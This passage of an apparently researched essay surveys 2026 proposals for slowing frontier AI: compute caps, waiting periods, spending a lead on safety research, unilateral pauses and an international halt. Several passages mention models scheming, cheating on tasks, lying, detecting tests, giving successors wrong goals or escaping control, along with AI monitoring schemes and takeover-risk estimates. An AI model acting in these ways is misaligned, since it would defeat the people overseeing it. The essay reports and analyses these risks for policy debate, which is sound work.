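| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the rapid acceleration that the project expects | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same two milestones |
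| One training run delayed by six weeks | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Compute cap of 15% | Starts in January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", the very fast progress expected once AI automates AI research |

Lifland's figures are medians from wide ranges, and he thinks the one for the training delay is slightly too low. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate. The rows also refer to different milestones, so the table is better for comparing orders of magnitude than for choosing between similar policies. The first row overstates the waiting period's effect, because Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models.

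The training delay gains so little time because almost everything else continues. But Anthropic wanted the six weeks for security and alignment work, and better security could matter even if dangerous capabilities arrive only three days later.

A waiting period slows research by making a company use older models, so its effect depends on how much the newest one would have helped. Suppose a company makes one unit of progress a month and needs ten more units to reach some milestone. A new model would double its speed and get it there in five months. With a two-month wait, it makes two units at the old speed and eight at the new one, which takes six months. The wait has cost one month. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the company would need one month without the wait and 2.8 with it, so the same wait would cost 1.8 months. As long as the company doesn't reach the milestone during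 the wait, the general formula is

delay = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*),

where *w* is the length of the wait and *s* is how many times faster the new model makes research.

A waiting period therefore has little effect while AI helps researchers only modestly, and a much larger effect when each new model greatly speeds up their work. The delays from successive models also add up, which helps explain why Lifland's estimates are larger for the later milestone. People who doubt that AI will greatly accelerate research have less reason to want a waiting period, but they should also expect it to cause less delay.

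A compute cap has a large effect immediately, because experiments, training and AI agents all run on the same chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

where *L* is research labor, both human and AI, and *C* is the computing power for research. Cutting capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 15% multiplies *C* by 0.23. If labor stayed the same, progress would fall to 51% of its former speed. If labor fell by the same proportion, because the company could run fewer AI agents, progress would fall to 23%. Something that takes six months at full speed would then take roughly one to two years. This is a much simpler calculation than the AI Futures Project's, but it makes a delay of about a year look plausible.

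How well each measure works also depends on what has been speeding up research. METR estimates that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic. Tadepalli argues that the share falls below half after accounting for the extra computing power a company would add to keep up with more productive researchers. If so, a cap could affect more of the acceleration than METR's estimate suggests.

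A cap on the share of computing power gets weaker as a company buys more chips. If a company's total doubles every year, 15% of the new total will equal 66% of the original total in a little over two years. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests avoiding this problem by limiting capabilities research to 10% of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

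Another weakness of caps on the share, according to the AI Futures Project, is that most of the time they gain comes while AI is still relatively weak. Time is more valuable later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research. Waiting periods gain most of their time later, which is a good argument for using both.

By these estimates, Anthropic's voluntary steps add up to about a month at most, and only if it keeps the 14-day wait. Lifland calls the trial useful practice but recommends a wait even longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes.

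### Proof of safety or fixed limits

Waiting periods and compute caps slow a company down whether or not its next model is dangerous. The alternative is to let each company move as fast as it can show is safe. It would present a safety case before using a model, and if outside auditors were unconvinced, it would have to stop until it had addressed their concerns. Amodei proposes both a fixed waiting period and, in his fifth principle, a rule that ties progress to safety.

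Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, would rather block the internal use of models than move computing power away from capabilities research. He mostly has in mind blocking models based on risk assessments. Lifland and Dean's reply, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), compares compute caps with fixed limits on which models may do AI research. They find caps about as good or slightly better, because caps slow research immediately, though limits on models have more lasting benefits. Ideally they would use both, but if one turned out to be much easier to get adopted, they would push for that one. They say they may well change their minds. The two sides are fairly close on what to limit and differ more on whether to rely on risk assessments.

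The argument for safety-based rules is that people care about risk, and the amount of delay is only a stand-in for it. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, a compute cap would only slow the company's work with that model. A safety-based rule would make the company stop using it altogether, as it should. Such a rule would also reward companies for choosing safer designs that cost more to run, because a company with a safer design could move faster. The AI Futures Project made these arguments in August, when it said its best guess at the ideal system was a limit on the level of risk.

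The project also tried to put a number on that maximum. It supposed that full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control from people, and that good regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that came to an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A rule built around proof of safety might therefore have to allow far more risk than other industries' standards do if it also had to keep a country in the race.

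Westover, also writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks safety cases are currently the wrong basis for setting the pace of AI development. Nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to approve. Dangerous work would probably continue with official approval. Regulators could also favor some companies over others, and that bias would be harder to detect in a judgment about risk than in a chip count.

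Even perfect judgments about each model would miss some dangers. A company with a safe model but poor security might lose its training methods to thieves who would use them recklessly. Westover also compares relying on safety cases to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The driver might know exactly where the edge is, but the brakes might work more slowly than expected. Slowing down now also gives rivals better evidence that a company is serious than promising to stop later.

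Westover's alternative is to restrict research now, for example by barring models less than six months old from AI research, while people develop a science of risk assessment. This differs less than it seems from the project's August position, which already said that a risk limit would need more preparation and could fail badly if governments or assessors did a poor job. Both positions allow for safety-based rules once assessments are good enough. Until then, strict auditors might have to refuse almost every very capable model, while less demanding ones would be approving models on weak evidence. Fixed limits avoid that choice, but someone still has to pick the numbers, and nobody has good evidence on how much delay is enough.

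Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, thinks a lasting policy needs several kinds of rule in sequence. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he distinguishes limits on inputs (such as computing power), safety standards that companies must meet before going further, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but Leicht thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

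He also argues that governments will probably try to slow AI down soon, even if no one has worked out a good way to do it. In that case, they may simply shut down a laboratory or ban new models, so even people who want fast progress have a reason to help design a better method. They could support slower progress without supporting strict safety standards, because the extra time would help cyberdefenders and lawmakers adapt.

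Foreign competition limits how much any of these designs can slow development. Amodei accepts that if democratic countries slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the United States has more room to slow down than a lead of a few months suggests, because it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI systems do more of the research, that advantage should increasingly turn into faster progress, making it easier for the United States to speed up again if China came too close.

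## The view that a leader should spend its lead on safety research

Spending the lead means a leading developer stops advancing and does safety research until its rivals are about to catch up. The plan's main defenders would prefer a global halt but doubt they will get one. They want careful companies to be ahead when AI becomes most dangerous, so that those companies have some time to make it safe. Pacing would slow companies down from now on, while this plan lets them go fast at first and then has them stop.

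### Alexander's Plan C

In *Against SURA* (October 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues at length that a leader should spend its lead on safety research. He sorts strategies into two groups. Plan A is to work for a global pause, hopefully one that lasts decades. Plan C is for a world where that fails and the race goes on.

Under Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to stop together for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't take it seriously lasts. They spend that time on alignment research, using models on the brink of superintelligence. Just before that company overtakes them, they release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this "a dangerous plan" with many subtle points to get right, but finds it hard to think of a better one if nobody can arrange a global pause in time.

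Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology to check that countries obey a treaty. Plan C needs careful companies that have good alignment teams and as long a lead as possible, and that will stop when the time comes. Alexander thinks people worried about AI should work as hard as they can for Plan A and keep Plan C as a backup. Until about 2023, he writes, most of them thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for Plan C. ChatGPT then made the public take AI seriously, and a pause began to look more achievable. He thinks they have since shifted too far toward Plan A and now damage Plan C while making Plan A little or no more likely.

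He calls the position he opposes SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". It holds that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their employees should quit, and that a careful country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries carry on. As he defines it, SURA has no plan for what to do if the race continues anyway.

### Why late research may be worth more

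Alexander wants companies to save their lead for the end because the best models will then be able to do much of the research. Suppose AI makes safety research twice as fast today and will make it ten times as fast just before superintelligence. A month's pause today would produce as much research as people could do in two months without AI, while a month's pause at the end would produce ten months' worth.

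The advantage shrinks if AI can't speed up all of the work. If people have to do a quarter of it at the old speed, perhaps because someone has to check the results, researchers get 1.6 months' worth of research done in the month today and 3.1 in the later month. The later month is then worth about twice as much as the month today, instead of five times.

Late research is also more dangerous. The models doing the work might have the wrong goals, and their developers would have little time to find out. The companies also have to recognize the brink before they cross it. Stopping a month too early uses up a month of their lead on work with slightly weaker models, which is better than stopping a month too late, when they may have already built the system they were afraid of. A company that is unsure where the brink is should therefore stop well before its best guess.

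### Greenblatt's five plans

The letters come from an earlier debate. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had ranked five plans by the political will they require. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated how much time for safety work each level of political will would allow.

| Plan | Who acts | What safety research gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Countries, in close cooperation | 10 years |
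| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited amount of computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk that AI takes over at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These figures are one researcher's judgments, but they reflect how much he thinks serious effort could achieve. Under Plan C, the company would use its few months to prepare AI systems to take over the safety work, even if the handoff was "janky". Under Plan D, the small team would try to get useful research out of the models and prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe.

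Alexander's Plan C is broader than Greenblatt's and includes much of what lies between a global pause and no effort. Greenblatt concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. He doesn't think these plans are the best outcome, and he co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040.

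### How long the leads are

Casper and colleagues estimate that downloadable models, including strong Chinese ones, are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, which gives a rough idea of the lead over China. Parrack also treats the American lead as a matter of months. The gap varies by ability, so a company could be a year ahead in one skill and three months ahead in another, and the plan depends on its lead in dangerous skills.

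Neither estimate covers the gaps between the leading American companies. Outsiders can't compare these companies' internal models, so they can't tell whether two companies with equally good products are months apart, or whether a company that seems to be ahead has anything better than what it has released.

The gaps between companies matter less if the companies stop together. Suppose the leader is one month ahead of a second American company, two months ahead of a third, and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. The leader can stop for one month by itself. If the second company joins, they can stop for two months, and if the third also joins, they can stop for six. But if the second company refuses, the leader still has only one month, even if the third is willing. A single careless company close behind the leader can ruin the plan.

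The time for research is also shorter than the lead. Rivals can usually make the same progress faster than the leader did, because they can learn from what it published and have better AI to help them. Suppose they go 1.5 times as fast. The leader also doesn't know exactly how far behind they are, so it leaves a margin of four weeks. It needs another four weeks to train and test the final model using what it has learned.

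| Lead | Time until rivals catch up | Time left for research |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 6 weeks | None |
| 3 months | 9 weeks | 1 week |
| 6 months | 17 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 9 months | 26 weeks | 18 weeks |
| 12 months | 35 weeks | 27 weeks |

With these numbers, a six-month lead leaves much more than twice as much time for research as a three-month lead. Greenblatt's range for Plan C leaves between zero and about four months for research. Theft of the leader's model could eliminate even a long lead. A short lead also makes demanding safety measures harder to adopt, as Decker argues in support of Alexander.

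### Whether building a lead uses up time

A company can lengthen its lead by going faster, but this brings the danger closer for everyone. In his reply to Alexander, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists this objection, that racing burns valuable time, among the key arguments for stopping.

Suppose a careful company would reach the brink of superintelligence in 24 months and a careless rival would reach it in 27. The careful company speeds up and gets there in 18 months. The rival learns from its progress and gets there in 24. The lead has grown from three months to six, but the careless rival has dangerous AI three months sooner than it would have.

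Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful late research is than early research. If AI doubles the speed of safety research before the brink and multiplies it by ten afterward, the slower path produces 78 months' worth of research (24 × 2 + 3 × 10) and the faster one produces 96. But if people still have to do a quarter of the work at the old speed, racing has no advantage, because both paths produce between 47 and 48 months' worth.

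This comparison leaves out that companies would put far more people and computing power into safety during the stop than before it, which favors building a lead. But it also leaves out that governments, universities and the public can use only the calendar time. Better models inside one company may not make up for losing three months to negotiate a treaty or protect hospitals from cyberattacks. Anyone who thinks a global agreement is within reach should be especially reluctant to give up those months.

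### Whether the plan is just racing

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the plan on moral grounds. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it to the openly nationalist view that America should race to dominate AI. He writes that the tone is very different, but "functionally, the two plans amount to basically the exact same thing". In both, people decide that they are the good guys and so should build powerful AI before the bad guys do.

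Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own earlier essays. Alexander had argued that people should prefer methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. A lead in AI is the second kind, since it helps a reckless company as much as a careful one. Buterin also asks what would happen if everyone followed the same rule. If two companies each believe they are the careful one, each will try to get further ahead, creating the race both wanted to avoid.

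Alexander replied that he would much rather bargain. His first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies, though he accepts that they might fail to agree. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

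Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government. A second group arms itself to overthrow it first, then arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the second group or arrest it too. In another, a company that works on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

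These comparisons differ mainly in whether the better side's project is itself deadly. A Ukrainian victory would not destroy Ukraine, but a superintelligence could kill everyone no matter who built it. Alexander's comparisons fit better if careful companies would probably succeed in aligning it, and Pace's fit better if those companies would probably fail, because their project would then be nearly as bad as the one they are racing against. Pace's Mexican example also includes a government strong enough to stop both groups, while Alexander wants Plan C for a world where no such authority has acted.

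Alexander has a harder time answering Buterin's question about what happens if everyone follows the rule. Plan C works only if the leading companies recognize one another as careful, but each has a financial reason to doubt its rivals. The plan also requires a company to give up its lead when that lead is most valuable. OpenAI once promised something similar in its charter, but its 2026 principles don't include that promise.

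### Stopping alone

In a unilateral pause, a developer or country stops advancing whether or not others do. Alexander argues against this because the careless companies would carry on, and no careful company would have a lead left to spend on safety research.

Greenblatt's figures can be used to estimate how much such a pause would have to raise the chance of a global deal. Suppose that chance is 10% if the careful companies continue, and that Plan C, which would otherwise apply, carries a 30% risk of takeover. With Greenblatt's 7% risk under a deal, the chance of avoiding takeover is 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.70, or about 72%. If the careful companies instead stop for good and no deal follows, only careless companies are left, and Greenblatt's 75% risk applies. The pause would therefore have to raise the chance of a deal from 10% to about 70% to do as well as continuing.

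But if Plan C would carry a 65% risk, the pause would only have to raise the chance of a deal to 23%. So two people who agree about politics can still disagree about a unilateral pause because they disagree about how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz respects the view that alignment is very unlikely to succeed under Plan C, but isn't fully convinced. He agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best, that it probably won't happen, and that many of the good outcomes would come from Plan C.

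They differ more about the effect of small steps. Mowshowitz thinks the most extreme calls for companies to stop could hurt Plan C. He expects reasonable versions to help both plans, though he isn't certain. This is plausible because a public campaign can make a company's leaders more careful even if they don't stop. The calculation above covers only the extreme case, in which every careful company stops for good.

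The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose a weak version of the pause to argue against. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a conditional pause, which ends if others don't join. It would work like this:

- A frontier developer announces that it has stopped capabilities research. It can stop only its frontier training runs, or also stop small experiments aimed at improving capabilities.
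- The company defines the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which disrupts its other work less than a definition negotiated with rivals would. It offers to strengthen the definition later, so that other companies and countries can adopt something compatible.
- Staff who worked on capabilities move to alignment or to products and keep their jobs.
- If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, training resumes.

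A pause that fails to bring about a deal does much less harm than a permanent stop that fails. Suppose the careful companies lose a few months of their lead, and the risk under Plan C rises from 30% to 35%. To break even on risk, the pause then has to raise the chance of a deal from 10% to only 26%, while a permanent stop would have to raise it to 70%. A company that pauses only its training runs should lose even less of its lead, because its researchers can keep finding better methods, but rivals may find that kind of pause less convincing for the same reason.

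Companies could instead promise to pause if their rivals do. Irving argues that this promise isn't necessarily easier to get than an unconditional pause, even though a company that makes it gives up nothing until others act. A company that pauses unconditionally only has to control its own work, while one that makes the promise has to decide whether its rivals have really paused, and the evidence will be ambiguous. A rival might announce a pause but continue with small experiments, or stop training because it has run out of chips. The company also has to consider how its rivals will react to its own decision. Irving doubts that companies tend to act on this kind of evidence.

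Irving's own plan doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because the company eventually has to judge whether others have joined. But while the evidence is unclear, the company stays paused until it decides to resume, whereas one that had only promised to pause if others did would keep training. The paused company can also set a date for that decision in advance, which would limit the loss if nobody joins.

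### Whether safety-minded staff should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Alexander disagrees because Plan C depends on good alignment teams and on leaders who will give up their lead, and both are harder to get if the most worried employees have left.

*Ten people on the inside* gives a reason to stay even at a careless company. It argues that ten thoughtful people with a minimal budget could substantially reduce the risk from such a company, so every major developer should have at least a few. This is close to Greenblatt's Plan D. But the essay also predicts that many more worried people will be outside the company than inside it, and recommends that those outside prepare research the insiders can use, which people who leave can also do.

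Mowshowitz thinks that quitting while raising the alarm obviously gets attention. Pace's doomsday example also supports leaving, since someone who stays at such a company helps it and makes it look respectable. Staff who stay can say they are reducing the danger, but their employer can use their presence to reassure customers and governments.

The case for leaving is stronger for capabilities researchers than for safety researchers. A company that loses a capabilities researcher may slow down a little or hire a replacement, but a company that barely cares about safety may not replace a safety researcher who leaves. The ten-person argument is therefore weakest for capabilities staff, and also fairly weak for the hundredth safety researcher at a careful company, who might do more good by moving to a careless one. But a careful company needs people who will press it to stop at the critical moment,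 and its leaders may listen more to staff they could lose than to critics who have already left.

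## The view that development must stop first, by international agreement

Supporters of this view think no company or country is far enough ahead to make superintelligence safe before its rivals catch up, so they want governments to agree to stop the race everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) version of such an agreement would freeze AI capabilities for as long as necessary, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's version would let capabilities grow under supervision to the level of the best human experts, hold them there for several years, and allow superintelligence in about 2040.

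### The case for stopping everywhere

MIRI's argument starts from how short the leads in AI development are. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

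Scher and colleagues think alignment could take much longer than that, because developers have not yet solved far easier problems, such as keeping models from cheating on tasks or lying to users. They accept that experts disagree about how hard alignment is, and see this as a reason to prepare for a long halt, since governments can end one early if the research goes well. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

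They also agree with Bensinger and colleagues that people could not recover from a failure with superintelligence, so they think even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. This part of the argument doesn't depend on MIRI's much more pessimistic view of the odds.

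Scher and colleagues disagree with people who would rather wait until AI is closer to being dangerous. They argue that nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous model, and that stopping companies from training such a model is easier than controlling its use afterward. In *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, the researcher Katja Grace adds that stopping takes time, during which the danger keeps growing. She also thinks one successful pause would make a later one much more likely.

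### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would limit how many arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Anyone may go ahead without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run first and may monitor it |
| More than 10^24 | Countries ban it, with some exemptions |
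| More than 10^23, when retraining an existing model | Countries ban it, with some exemptions |

Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, need around a week to perform 10^22 operations and would need almost two years to reach the limit of 10^24. Under the draft, any larger group of chips has to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor, so a developer who stayed outside the system could break the limit only very slowly. The limit is also low by current standards. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took three times as many operations, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025, though people could keep using those models.

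Limiting computing power would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10^24 operations would produce a model that takes 243 times as many operations to train today. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, may alone have saved about two years' worth of computing power.

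The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across chips in separate locations, better AI chips, and better ways to make them. An international body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

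Safety researchers could keep studying existing models, and the international body could exempt safety evaluations from the training limits. New alignment methods would be harder to develop, because officials might restrict any research that also improves capabilities. Training runs above 10^22 operations would also be limited to approved techniques, so a researcher with a new idea would have to test it in smaller runs or persuade officials to approve it.

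The halt would have no fixed end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when alignment researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. Other conditions might include strong protection against misuse and a development project that the whole world can monitor, so that lifting the halt would not restart the race.

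The draft by Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption has weakened since November 2025, and Claude now does a substantial part of Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could do that much, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require more intrusive measures. A halt that started now would probably need those controls.

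### AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a fictional history of the years up to 2040 that it intends as a recommendation, not a prediction. The project chose this form because it thinks most AI policies turn out to be unworkable when someone tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to prevent superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

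Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains its main stages in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The date when companies resume making more capable models comes from *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026), a list of questions for further research.

| Period | What happens to capabilities |
|---|---|
| 2029 | Companies pause while the two governments find the world's AI chips and move them into data centers that both can inspect |
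| From January 2030 | Companies train more capable models, up to a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Capabilities stop at about the level of top human experts |
| About 2040 | People hand some powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they are confident are aligned, and superintelligence follows |

Companies would compete and sell their models throughout the slowdown, but they would have to make their AI research public. Change would still feel very fast. The economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

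Alexander gives several reasons for not taking longer. Treaties break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The AI Futures Project expects that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and methods might eventually let a university laboratory do the same. The plan is to finish the research before any of this happens.

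Most of that research would take place during the stop at human-expert level, when AI systems would do most of the work. Because these systems might not be aligned, safety would depend at first on control, which means preventing a system from doing serious harm even if it tries. The systems would run in heavily guarded data centers, where AI from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also build deliberately misaligned models to test whether such models could escape.

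The first aim would be to make the systems trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Billions of them could then do tens of billions of researcher-years of work on alignment. In the best case, they would replace current AI with a more mathematical kind and prove that the new kind was aligned, or at least that it would accept correction. Meanwhile, people would have to decide what values the aligned systems should have and whose orders they should follow.

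*AI 2040* has a supplement called the Alignment Roadmap, but Greenblatt and Larsen wrote it for a company with a lead of only 1 to 12 months, as in Greenblatt's Plan C. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* divides it into four phases:

- **Preparation** lasts until AI makes the labor that goes into AI research about three times as productive. Models are still too weak to threaten humanity directly.
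- **Mitigation** begins when models become very useful for safety research but might also be scheming, which means hiding their real goals. The company tries to prevent harm and get good work out of them.
- **The pause** starts when models are capable enough to take over AI research and safety research, if only people could trust them. The company uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy.
- **After the handoff**, AI systems manage the development of their successors.

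Greenblatt and Larsen call the roadmap a "very rough draft" and say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result of following it with such a short lead. The companies in *AI 2040* could take the same steps in the same order but pause for years instead of months. They might also have time for alternatives that the roadmap describes as almost hopeless for a single company. One is to run copies of human brains on computers. The roadmap's guess is that this would take three to five years with powerful AI and an enormous budget.

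### Whether capabilities may grow

The two designs differ mainly on whether AI should do the alignment research. MIRI would stop development before models can automate AI research and leave alignment research mostly to people. The AI Futures Project would deliberately build models that can do both kinds of research, because it thinks people can control them and check enough of their work.

Scher and colleagues doubt this. They argue that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. The plan also needs systems that are either already aligned or still useful while people control them, and they consider each unlikely. If they are right, *AI 2040* would bring the world close to superintelligence with billions of systems that nobody could trust. If the AI Futures Project is right, MIRI's plan would forgo the best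 alignment researchers available and make the halt much longer than necessary.

MIRI's limit on training operations would be easier to apply than a ceiling on capability. Inspectors can count the operations in a planned training run, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A capability ceiling therefore depends on testing models after training, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

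Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, also thinks it would be easier to stop now. In *AI 2040*, most people would depend on AI for their income by the time capabilities had to stop, and companies would be very close to something far more powerful. But by then the two governments would have several years of practice enforcing limits together.

### Whether a halt would ever end

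Other critics share Decker's fear that a pause would never end. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this risk is low. She compares the fear to that of a person on fire who doesn't want anyone to put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe.

Her earlier essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, to show that restraint is common. In one of her examples, restraint lasted about 30 years. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s until the 2000s.

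MIRI's draft could have a similar problem. Raising the limits would require the consent of both the United States and China, so either could prolong the halt after researchers thought it was safe to end. But a country that badly wanted to restart could leave the agreement. With so much money and military power at stake, an early collapse seems more likely than a permanent halt, and the AI Futures Project worries more about a collapse.

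### Stored-up hardware

If factories kept making chips during a halt, developers could use all of them at once when it ended. Years of progress might then happen in months, with little time to notice problems.

Larsen describes a version of this objection by the researcher Tom Davidson, who says that *AI 2040* adds "dry tinder". The scenario's rules keep a great deal of computing power away from capabilities research, and companies could quickly redirect it to that research if the rules collapsed. Larsen's best guess is that a tenth of the computing power for research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds in the other direction, ten times as much computing power would fit a year of that progress into two months.

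The obvious remedy is to limit chips. MIRI's draft would let governments cap production at the amount needed to replace old chips and expand modestly. Since AI chips usually last only a few years, the world's supply would not grow much under such a cap. The ban on research into better training methods would also keep unused methods from accumulating. Larsen suggests a version of *AI 2040* that relies mainly on limiting computing power, which he thinks would also be easier to enforce. This version would produce less economic growth than the original plan, because much of that growth comes from running more AI.

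### Research without new models

Another objection is that alignment research can't make much progress while capabilities stand still. People who made this argument in 2023 pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and small experiments. Much of that work, including MIRI's, turned out to have little to do with modern AI.

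A halt would now leave researchers with models that can write most of a leading company's code, cheat on tasks and recognize when they are being tested. Nobody can yet explain why these models behave as they do, so researchers could learn from them for years without training anything more capable.

The objection is stronger against a halt of several decades. If Kaplan is right that the most serious problems appear only near human ability, researchers can't check their solutions on much weaker models. MIRI accepts this disadvantage because it thinks systems near human ability may be too dangerous to build. *AI 2040* largely avoids it because researchers would get more capable models to study throughout the early 2030s.

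### The cost of waiting

Delaying superintelligence also delays its benefits, which could include cures for most diseases and for aging. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left to live. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy if

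(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medical benefits. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

Few people want to delay superintelligence forever, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for safety research to reduce the risk. In most cases his answer is less than ten years. A rough version of his calculation shows why. With 40 years left on average, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, so another year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5% of its current value.

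Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting the first year is worthwhile because it raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%. Waiting stops being worthwhile after almost nine years, when the risk has fallen to 20% and another year would raise the chance of success only from 80% to 82%, a relative gain of 2.5%. If the risk instead starts at 90% and research removes only 2% of the remaining risk each year, waiting is worthwhile for about 24 years under the same rule.

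By this reasoning, *AI 2040*'s ten-year delay is therefore roughly the right length if the risk is fairly high and research goes well. A delay of decades also makes sense if alignment is as dangerous and difficult as MIRI believes. Bostrom's model is a good argument against a long halt only for people who think the risk is lower, or that research would reduce it either quickly or hardly at all.

The model also counts only people who are alive today. Bostrom says in a preface to the paper that the best time overall also depends on other important factors. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and he showed in 2003 that very long delays can be worthwhile for someone who cares about those generations. Even some people who might benefit from hurrying reject the idea. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes in *Full speed ahead* that he finds arguments for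 accelerating AI "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

A halt would not delay every benefit. MIRI's draft allows AI for drug discovery and other specific medical uses. In *AI 2040*, human-level systems would work on medicine throughout the second half of the 2030s, and Alexander expects them to cure cancer by 2035. In many cases, Bostrom prefers to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before going further, which is much closer to *AI 2040* than to MIRI's plan. But he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

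## Does competition crowd out safety work?

People who think safety research can keep up inside competing companies expect much of its funding to come from competition. The other three views hold that competition takes time and effort away from safety, but draw different conclusions. Supporters of pacing think common rules can remove enough of the competitive pressure. People who want the leading company to use its lead for safety work think a company far enough ahead can resist the pressure for a few months. Supporters of an international halt think no company can resist it for long enough.

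Mathematical models show how competition could crowd out safety work, and when it would not. The evidence that it does is more limited and comes from one experiment and from what AI companies have done.

### Trading safety for speed

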